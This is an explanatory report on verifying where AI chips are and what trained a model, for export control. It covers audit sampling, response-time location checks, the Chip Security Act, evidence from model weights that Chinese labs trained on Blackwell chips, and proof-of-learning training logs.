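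Checking a random sample takes far less work than checking every chip. If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding its chip in place. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This works about as well for a registry of a million chips as for one of 30,000.

An audit can find nothing missing even when many chips are gone. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, nearly five times the 2,048 that Arcee used to train Trinity Large. Auditors would need about 1,460 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 2,048 chips were missing from a million.

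Auditors must also draw the sample from the whole registry. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and one site has sold all of its chips. If auditors count every chip at three random sites, they will inspect 30,000 chips and have a 3% chance of choosing the site that sold them. A sample of 300 chips drawn at random from the whole registry has a 95% chance of including at least one sold chip, but auditors will have to visit about 95 sites to check the sample.

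The auditors should choose which chips to inspect without giving notice, and switch each one on to catch dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case. A chip may seem to be missing only because of a clerical error, so the auditors need to ask for the repair and shipping papers before they call it diversion.

### How response time limits distance

Remote checks would save most of that travel. Satellite navigation is a poor way to do them, because the signals often don't reach inside data centres, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses are no better, since an owner can route traffic through another country. Response time is harder to fake. A check works like this:

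1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that it alone holds.
3. The landmark tests the signature with the matching public key, which the maker recorded for that chip. A valid signature shows that this key produced the answer.
4. The landmark measures the time from sending the number to receiving the answer, and converts it into a maximum distance.

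Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in Johor, and a signed answer arrives after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 400 km away. It could be in Singapore, much of Peninsular Malaysia or part of Indonesia, but it can't be in China. Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so any answer within 19 milliseconds rules it out. Knowing that a chip isn't in China is often enough for export control. Finding the building would take more landmarks, each of which limits the chip to a circle, and the area where the circles overlap is smaller.

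**Delays loosen the cap.** Cables rarely run straight, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. In data that IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. That delay gives a cap of 35,600 km, which doesn't exclude any place on Earth. A chip that is where its owner says it is can therefore fail a check if its connection is slow. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit beyond which the landmark can't rule out a restricted country.

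*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later implementation plan with the same title as Brass and Aarne's paper, suggests taking about 20 readings and using the fastest. It also suggests flagging a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days.

**A relay doesn't help the owner.** Someone who has moved the chip to Shenzhen might leave a small computer in Johor to answer for it. That computer receives the challenge almost at once but can't sign it, so it has to forward the challenge to the chip, about 2,600 km away, and wait for the signature. The round trip over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, over the limit of 19.

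The relay works only if the owner can copy the key out of the chip. The computer in Johor could then sign the random number without the chip and answer in under a millisecond, while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The numbers also have to be unpredictable, or the owner could have the chip sign them beforehand and store the answers in Johor.

Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre because their signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Allowing for such links means assuming 150 km per millisecond of round trip, which lowers the limit for Hainan to 13 milliseconds. No reply from Hainan could arrive sooner, but IAPS's experiments with real connections suggested that a rule this strict might reject more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are. That would be less of a problem between Singapore and Johor than in places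 far from a landmark.

Location checks are harder near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland. To prove that it isn't in Kaliningrad, a chip in Gdansk would have to answer a local landmark within about one millisecond, including the time it takes to sign its reply.

Landmarks can make tighter estimates by learning how long messages usually take over known distances. The implementation plan cites a study that achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, though the study located ordinary network computers. These estimates also assume an ordinary connection. A private fibre line is faster than the public internet, so it can make a distant chip look nearer than it is. IAPS estimated that leasing one from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with a large cluster could easily afford.

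### Trials and products

The method has worked in a demonstration on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a donor to Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors. If so, many chips would need new firmware rather than a new design, and IAPS reportedly thinks this could take as little as six months.

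IAPS's cost estimate has risen. IAPS estimated in a 2024 paper that a simple system would cost less than $1 million for several years, but Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is about the price of four of the GB300 modules that Speedmatrix ordered, so cost is a weak argument against trying such a system.

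In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it was to work first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia now requires its neocloud partners abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, but a smuggler can still disconnect a server, so the most useful sign may be a chip that stops reporting. To notice that, Nvidia needs a reliable list of the chips that should report, which a registry would provide.

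GeoComply, best known for checking the location of online gamblers, also sells a response-time check for AI chips, which it describes in *Location verification for export controls*. Public evidence for all these systems is still mostly demonstrations and company descriptions. A convincing trial would cover thousands of chips in several countries and include a team paid to try to cheat the checks.

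### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the main US attempt to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton's original bill would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification to covered chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required licence holders to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

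Later versions give the government more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies that control the chips, response-time checks and other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. That version gives Commerce up to a year to impose a requirement.

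So the Act could pass without requiring any remote location checks. Rehman (2026) also points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, and could presumably borrow chips to fill the gaps. The 95% in the sampling example would then mean very little. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random selection and short notice.

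By July 2026 the Act was one of three chip bills due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bills.

House Republicans then published a new text of the defence bill. It caps chip shipments to China and bans licences for the most advanced chips, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), but these limits don't show whether the location provisions survived. The Act was not law as of 9 December. It has a good chance of becoming law through the defence bill, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

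### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's location software is better evidence that the basic method is feasible, but it doesn't show that the method works when owners cheat.

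**Security holes.** Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract a chip's key. If every chip has its own key, a thief must repeat the extraction for each one, unless a software flaw exposes them all. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint, a set of small physical differences that are hard to copy. In small tests, they re-identified up to 100% of chips. Before a regulator could rely on the method, it would have to work on many thousands of chips of the same model, after years of wear. Attackers could also target landmarks. IAPS cites work in which control of a third of them shifted a computer's apparent location by about 700 km.

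**Customer trust.** Chip companies fear that buyers will avoid hardware that reports to an American server. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, replies that response-time checks protect privacy and that location checks would let the United States approve more exports. The check itself does protect privacy, because a chip can sign a random number without disclosing its code or data, but a full record of locations would still reveal how much computing a company has and where. Whether exports increase depends on whether BIS relaxes other controls in return. Both sides have money at stake. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support, including GeoComply, develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

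In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. A year later, Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A location check doesn't let anyone control the chip, but the suspicion that it could has some basis, because both IAPS and the implementation plan discuss slowing or disabling chips that fail the check. A buyer can't know that a future update won't add this ability. Outside inspection of the firmware and a legal ban on remote shutdown would address the suspicion better than another denial from the seller.

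**Old chips.** The committee's version of the Act covers chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins, so it would do little about chips already in China. Operators elsewhere could install new firmware on older models that have a suitable key, and a registry could add chips without such a key when they are repaired or resold. But old chips will keep working for years, and a sponsor who wants to avoid checks can look for them second-hand.

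### Correct entries and hidden tenants

A registry and a location check can establish that a particular chip was in Johor on a given date and that a particular company held title to it. They don't establish who controlled the chip, because control can be split among several parties. The owner can sell the chip, the data centre can cut its power and, under a bare-metal lease, the tenant decides what it computes.

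INF Tech's rented servers in Indonesia would probably have passed every check. The implementation plan excludes cloud use of chips located in permitted countries. In Megaspeed's case, a registry could correctly list Speedmatrix as the owner of the modules in Malaysia, but the entry would not show what Apex's deposits bought.

For tracing, an ownership entry is most useful for finding other records. An investigator who has a server's serial number can use the registry to identify the company that should know who leased the server. That company's lease can then help locate the tenant logs. The dates can also show whether the chips were in the building when the training run took place.

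A registry could also name the tenant, but owners would have to update it whenever the tenant changed, which happens many times a day at some clouds. Each company could also report only the customer it knows. In Tavrin's case, the entries would stop at Ansel Data, as the customer checks did, and location checks would show the 512 chips in the right building throughout the 20-day run.

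## DeepSeek's Nvidia chips and the evidence in published weights

Registries and location checks can track a chip but may never identify the model it trained. An investigator can also start with a published model and work back to the hardware. DeepSeek is the best-known test of that approach because US officials and competitors have been accusing it since January 2025 of using banned chips, and it has said very little in response.

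### A hidden stock of Hopper chips

DeepSeek's paper on V3 says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering documents, that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of export controls.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis soon published a similar total, but with a mix of chips that made it a different allegation. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, had access to around 50,000 chips from Hopper, Nvidia's generation before Blackwell. About 10,000 were H800s, 10,000 were H100s and most of the rest were H20s. The H800 was lawful to export to China until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, whereas the H100 always needed a licence. On this breakdown, about four-fifths of the chips could have been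 lawful when DeepSeek or High-Flyer bought them. The companies could also have used the H100s lawfully by renting them abroad.

DeepSeek's own figure doesn't contradict either estimate, since a company can hold 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. In a September 2025 supplement to a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek also acknowledged owning A100s, an older chip that was lawful to export to China until 2022. Nvidia said in June 2025 that its review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s rather than H100s. Nvidia should know what it sold to Chinese distributors, but not necessarily about chips that reached DeepSeek through resellers.

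### Why Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales proved little

Also in January 2025, Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought chips through third parties in Singapore. Many commentators pointed to Nvidia's accounts, in which Singapore made up 18% of revenue, or more than $23 billion, for the financial year that ended that month. A city state with limited room for data centres could hardly be using that many chips.

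Nvidia answered that it sorts sales by the customer's billing address. Large companies often have one office handle invoices for the whole group, and many chose Singapore. According to the annual report, shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion. The gap between billed sales and shipments shows that most chips billed to Singapore went somewhere else, as they would if an American company's Singapore office paid for servers in Texas.

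The figures don't rule out diversion either. The $390 million of servers in Singapore's fraud case would fit easily within 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The servers might not appear in the Singapore figures at all, because server makers sold them and Nvidia may have billed those companies elsewhere. To determine whether particular servers were diverted, an investigator needs their invoice, delivery address and end-user statement rather than a national sales total.

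### Data centres abroad and dismantled servers

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around export controls, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official published no evidence and would not say whether the attempts had worked. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions. Nvidia repeated that DeepSeek had used H800 chips for its past models, but this didn't address the official's claims.

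In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* made a more specific accusation, reporting that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, the story relied on six unnamed sources, who described fake data centres used as fronts. Smugglers allegedly had the chips installed abroad, then took the equipment apart and brought it into China. China Money Network notes that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it.

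Six sources are stronger evidence than one, but readers can't tell whether all six saw the servers or heard the same account from one person. Nvidia's reply is also limited evidence, because a fake data centre would be designed to pass Nvidia's checks. The later Super Micro charges, which involve thousands of alleged dummy servers, make such a scheme more plausible, though they don't concern DeepSeek.

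In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Again, no documents were made public.

DeepSeek's silence is very weak evidence for these accusations. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that developers often don't say which hardware they used for training. DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports also omit its widely reported use of Huawei's Ascend chips, which US export law gives it no reason to hide.

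The accusations also tend to run together three ways of getting chips that had different legal consequences at the time:

| How DeepSeek could have got the chips | Chips it could apply to | Legal position before 19 November 2026 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before a ban | A100, H800, H20 | Lawful, and still lawful to use after the ban | Dated invoices and import records |
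| Rented abroad | Any, including Blackwell | Generally lawful if the chips' owner had acquired them properly | Rental contract, payments, provider's job logs |
| Smuggled into China | H100, Blackwell | Unlawful | Serial numbers, shipping records, the servers themselves |

### How a chip affects a model's starting weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The evidence comes only from weights that the developers released themselves, not from anyone's testimony. The method, which DePue calls checkpoint forensics, is to search the weights for traces of the values they had before training.

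Every weight needs a starting value. PyTorch, the software library that most developers use, can draw these values from a pseudorandom number generator called Philox. Its output looks random but depends entirely on an initial number, called the seed, and a few settings. Engineers can therefore repeat an experiment exactly by reusing the same seed and settings.

The chip divides the job among threads, which are small streams of work that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, fixed by the seed. The threads fill the first stretch of weights with one number each, then move on together to the next stretch. With three threads (A, B and C) or four (A to D), the first eight weights would be:

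| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

A2 is the same number in both rows, but it is in fourth place with three threads and fifth place with four. Someone who knows the lists can therefore use the numbers' positions to work out how many threads there were.

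The thread count depends on how many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, the Nvidia chip has. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads on each unit when it fills a large enough block of weights. The last column below applies the small example's pattern to the millionth weight in a block.

| Chip | Units | Threads | Where the millionth weight comes from |
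|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | Thread 188,992, fourth number |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | Thread 90,688, fourth number |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | Thread 66,112, fourth number |

The first 270,336 weights of a block would be identical on all three chip types, just as the first three weights are in the small example, so only the weights after that can distinguish the chips.

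### How the traces survive training

Training changes most of a language model's weights many times but barely changes a few of them. The model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. The rows for those tokens can keep their starting values almost exactly.

Unemployment Labs says the other weights keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. Even a weak relationship can be detected if there are many weights. Suppose the correlation between the starting and final values is 0.01 across 100 million weights. If the two sets were unrelated, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0001, which is one divided by the square root of 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 is 100 times that, or 100 sigma.

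Training leaves enough of a model's initial random numbers in its weights to recover the seed, and DePue's method uses the differences between the numbers that different chips generate as its evidence. An undated answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on* said that recovering a seed wouldn't be possible, because training changes the weights and different hardware might generate different numbers.

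*SeedPrints*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, provides some independent support, but only for the claim that traces of the seed survive training. It found that a seed gives an untrained model small biases in its predictions, which remain detectable throughout training. The paper used these biases to tell which models descend from the same starting weights, but didn't identify chips.

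### The search for a seed and a chip

The search works like this:

1. Choose a seed and a thread count, and generate the starting weights they would produce.
2. Compare the result with the traces in the published model.
3. Repeat with other combinations and keep the one that fits best.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights left out of the search.
5. If possible, run PyTorch with that seed on a real chip and compare the output.

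Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations, so the best match by luck alone should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20 sigma.

Sigma figures that large depend on assumptions, particularly that unrelated weights behave like independent random numbers. If neighbouring weights are correlated, the true figures are lower. Step 4 protects against a seed that fits only because the search tried so many, and step 5 doesn't need the independence assumption.

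DePue carried out step 5 on two models. According to the Russian security news site SecurityLab, standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. On a GB200, DePue reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A row in a model of this size normally contains thousands of numbers, so neither result is plausibly a coincidence.

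### Eleven models from four companies

The main comparison covers successive models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

| Company | Model | Released | Chip type that matches the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | Hopper |
| | V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300, confirmed on a B300 |
| | V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper |
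| | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper |
| | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300, confirmed on a GB200 |
| | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
| | M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The six Blackwell matches probably represent five training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. Each company would have needed a US licence to bring these chips into China, and nobody has reported one.

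Each company's change from Hopper to Blackwell supports the method. If a quirk of Chinese developers' software produced false Blackwell matches, the older models should often show them too. The two DeepSeek matches also fit the accusations of December 2025 and February 2026, both of which concerned the company's next model.

However, the results can't settle the January 2025 dispute, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 units. V3's match to Hopper is equally consistent with DeepSeek's account and with the accusation that it secretly used H100s.

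The best evidence of the method's error rate comes from 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method agreed with the disclosure every time, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence. The most relevant controls are the models trained on other chips, since only those could produce a false Blackwell match. One of the true Blackwell cases was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and its starting weights match a chip with 152 units.

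### Nvidia or AMD

An AMD chip, the MI300X, could produce the same pattern. Engineers can set it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and Owen reports that the researchers confirmed it then reproduces the same layouts. A full MI300X has 304 units, so 152 corresponds to half a chip, but 148 is harder to explain.

The researchers distinguished Nvidia chips from AMD chips by small differences in how they carry out one calculation. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, an essay on separate experiments with finished models, reports that such differences are usually consistent rather than random, so they could identify a particular setup. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers found 377 values for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

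The test could not rule out AMD chips for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what engineers do. Kimi K3's rows on the GB200 show that a GB200 can produce the weights, but they don't exclude other chips. The uncertainty matters little for export control, since AMD's MI300X is restricted too, but an investigator looking for the seller would need to know which company made the chips.

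### From starting weights to a training run

The method identifies the chips that created the starting weights. A developer could create them on one machine, save them and train on another. But in an ordinary large run, the training program creates the weights when the job starts, on the chips that will train them. Moving a run to a different type of chip takes engineering time and may slow the run down. Training on Blackwell chips is therefore the most likely explanation, unless other evidence suggests the run was moved.

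Unemployment Labs mostly keeps to that distinction, writing that the match supports the inference about training "without proving" it. DePue was less careful on X. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quotes him announcing "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. The more cautious wording is the better one to cite.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code contains traces of two generations of Nvidia chips. Moonshot built it on weights from its Hopper period, but a small added part matches the B200 or B300, which are newer Blackwell chips. Without that part, the model would have matched only Hopper, even if all the later training had taken place on Blackwell. A Hopper match therefore doesn't show that a developer lacked newer chips.

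Other Chinese companies illustrate the same problem. The newest models DePue could identify from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Yet Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and Tencent both had deals to rent Blackwell chips. They may have used those chips to serve models, or for training that started from older weights. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips from other makers. The model shows no Nvidia pattern, which fits that statement but can't confirm it.

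The size of the runs is less certain still. Unemployment Labs estimated each model's training compute from its size and training data, then assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed, mostly for two to three months. This gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000, and 2,000 to 3,000 for Kimi K3, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000. SecurityLab's summary gives about 3,000 and 4,500, so readers should check which version they have. The same method put DeepSeek-V3 at 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported, but one match doesn't show that the newer estimates are precise.

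### Place, owner and payer

A GB200 creates the same starting weights in Shanghai as in Johor, so matching a model's weights to the chip doesn't show where the chip was. The White House accused Moonshot of both acquiring GB300 servers and using GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Kimi K3's match to a GB200 or GB300 fits both parts of the accusation and doesn't help to choose between them.

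Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer didn't use Blackwell chips, a 20% chance that it rented them abroad and a 20% chance that it used smuggled ones. A convincing match practically eliminates the first possibility. Renting and smuggling would have produced the same match, so the chance of each rises from 20% to about 50%. Evidence that favours smuggling over renting would have to come from somewhere else, such as a serial number or a shipping record.

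A developer could have found a suitable cluster without smuggling chips. INF Tech, for example, lawfully rented racks in Indonesia that held about 2,300 chips. That is within the estimated range for every run except MiniMax-M3's, which Unemployment Labs put at no more than 2,000 chips. The match in size doesn't connect INF Tech to any of these models.

The chip type can still narrow the search for records. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 mainly in eight-chip servers, while most GB200s and GB300s come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne. An investigator looking into Kimi K3 can therefore focus on data centres with these racks. DeepSeek's V4 models match both kinds of chip, so the company probably used at least two sets of machines, perhaps from two suppliers.

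None of this identifies the sponsor. The weights contain no invoice, account name or instructions, and the developer's name comes from whoever published the model. If another company fine-tuned Kimi K3 and released it under a new name, the starting weights would still link it to Moonshot's original training run, but they wouldn't show who paid for that run or the fine-tuning.

### Removing or imitating the trace

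*DeepSeek's Blackwell Gambit*, from the news digest gentic.news, reports that US officials believed in February that DeepSeek might try to erase evidence that it had used Blackwell chips. Two months later, DeepSeek released both V4 models with the traces intact. It may not have tried to remove them, or may not have known that the starting weights could reveal the chip.

Developers now know about the test, and those that expect it can avoid it fairly easily because they control the code that creates the starting weights. The search also succeeds only if the seed is among the combinations tried. Engineers often choose short, memorable seeds, but PyTorch accepts any 64-bit seed, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities. Even with a known thread count, trying them all would take about three million times as many attempts as DePue made.

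Removing the trace after training is harder. A developer could replace the unused vocabulary rows, but the weak relationship in the other weights would remain. Adding random noise a tenth the size of the weights would lower the match in the earlier example from 100 sigma to only about 99.5, and could make the model worse.

A developer could also fake the pattern. The search uses software that calculates what each type of chip would have produced, and a developer could use the same kind of software to give a model trained on Blackwell chips a Hopper pattern. It could fake a Blackwell pattern too, though a Chinese company would have little reason to invite the accusation that it used those chips. The six matches are strong evidence partly because the developers released the models before the method was public, or within days of its publication in the case of Kimi K3.1-Pro. The test will be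 less informative for models whose training begins after November 2026, especially if it finds a Hopper pattern or no pattern.

DePue published code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work, but as of 16 November SecurityLab knew of no independent confirmation of all the findings. Checking the V4-Flash rows should be cheap, since it takes only one rented B300. A more useful test would be for someone else to train a set of models, move some of them between types of chip partway through, and ask DePue to identify the hardware without being told which was which. That would measure how often the method misidentifies training hardware that changed partway through, which the 24 disclosed models can't do if their developers started and finished on the same chips.

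## Training records that a third party can check

DePue had to search finished weights for traces because the developers had published so little about how they made them. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its account can keep a training transcript, a record of checkpoints, data order and settings that lets someone else repeat and check parts of the run. Researchers designed these records mostly for owners of stolen models and for customers who pay others to train models. In both cases the honest trainer wants the credit, so an investigator can expect to learn only a limited amount from transcripts about a sponsor who wants to stay hidden.

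### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the method that most later work builds on or attacks. Their idea was that a thief may have a model's final weights but won't have the long series of earlier versions that led to them. During training, the trainer logs:

- a checkpoint of the weights every so many steps
- which pieces of training data it used in each step
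- a hash of that data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data
- the settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The trainer encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it and publishes a time-stamped signature, so that nobody can copy it later and claim to have been first. The data itself can stay private until the verifier asks for it. The verifier then works through four steps:

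1. Check the signature, and test whether the starting weights look random. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a valid log too.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and pick the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each of those, load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training up to the next one, with the logged data and settings.
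4. Accept the log if the distance between the repeated weights and the logged weights is always within a set tolerance.

Without the test of whether the starting weights are random, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log only those steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, the test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after about seven steps of training.

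### A small example of tolerance and cost

Suppose a model has only two weights. One logged checkpoint is (0.500, −0.200) and the next is (0.530, −0.240). The verifier repeats the training steps between them and gets (0.531, −0.239). The distance from the logged checkpoint is √(0.001² + 0.001²), or about 0.0014. If the tolerance is 0.005, the log passes. If the trainer had made up the second checkpoint as (0.560, −0.200), the distance would be about 0.049 and the log would fail.

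A workable tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repeats, but far smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured error as a percentage of that distance. When they repeated a single step of an image model's training, the error was about 0.1%. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the error was about 96%, which put the repeat almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training one at a time.

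That run made 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps in each, for a total of 78,000 steps. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 39 steps, the checkpoints divide each pass into ten stretches. A verifier that repeats one stretch per pass does 7,800 steps, a tenth of the original work. It would still need practically all the data, because the chance that a given image appears in none of the 200 repeated stretches is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so a verifier could check a tenth of such a run with a much smaller share of the text.

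Checking a training run takes more storage and computing as the model grows. Tavrin, the invented developer with a 20-day run on 512 chips, might save 500 checkpoints, or about one an hour. At 60 gigabytes each, the weights would take up 30 terabytes. To continue training exactly from a checkpoint, the verifier also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which could bring the total to about 210 terabytes. Repeating 29 randomly chosen stretches would take about 14,300 chip-hours, or $36,000 at $2.50 an hour. If a tenth of the stretches were fake, the 29 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake stretch.

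### Why honest repeats differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. But if the computer first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total rounds to 1.01. Different types of chip divide long sums among their processing units differently, and the tiny differences that result grow over thousands of training steps.

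Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip. Repeated runs on the same type of chip produced identical models, but switching types changed the result, even with the same software, data order and seed. They also had to replace one of PyTorch's random-number functions, which gave inconsistent results on long inputs despite a fixed seed. This is probably the same quirk that DePue's checkpoint forensics relies on.

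Their solution is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer, which removes most of the differences. Rounding fails to remove them when results fall near a halfway point. If two chips are rounding to whole numbers and get 2.4999 and 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these results, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Using this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three chip types, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Training took 20% to 40% longer. The log for the language model came to about 20 megabytes a step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of its entries.

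Once honest repeats of a training run match exactly, the auditor no longer has to allow for small differences. The trainer and auditor can each combine the hashes of all their checkpoints into one code and compare the codes. If the codes differ, they compare hashes for half the run, then a quarter, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first mismatch in ten rounds, and a judge repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A trainer that refuses to answer fails the audit.

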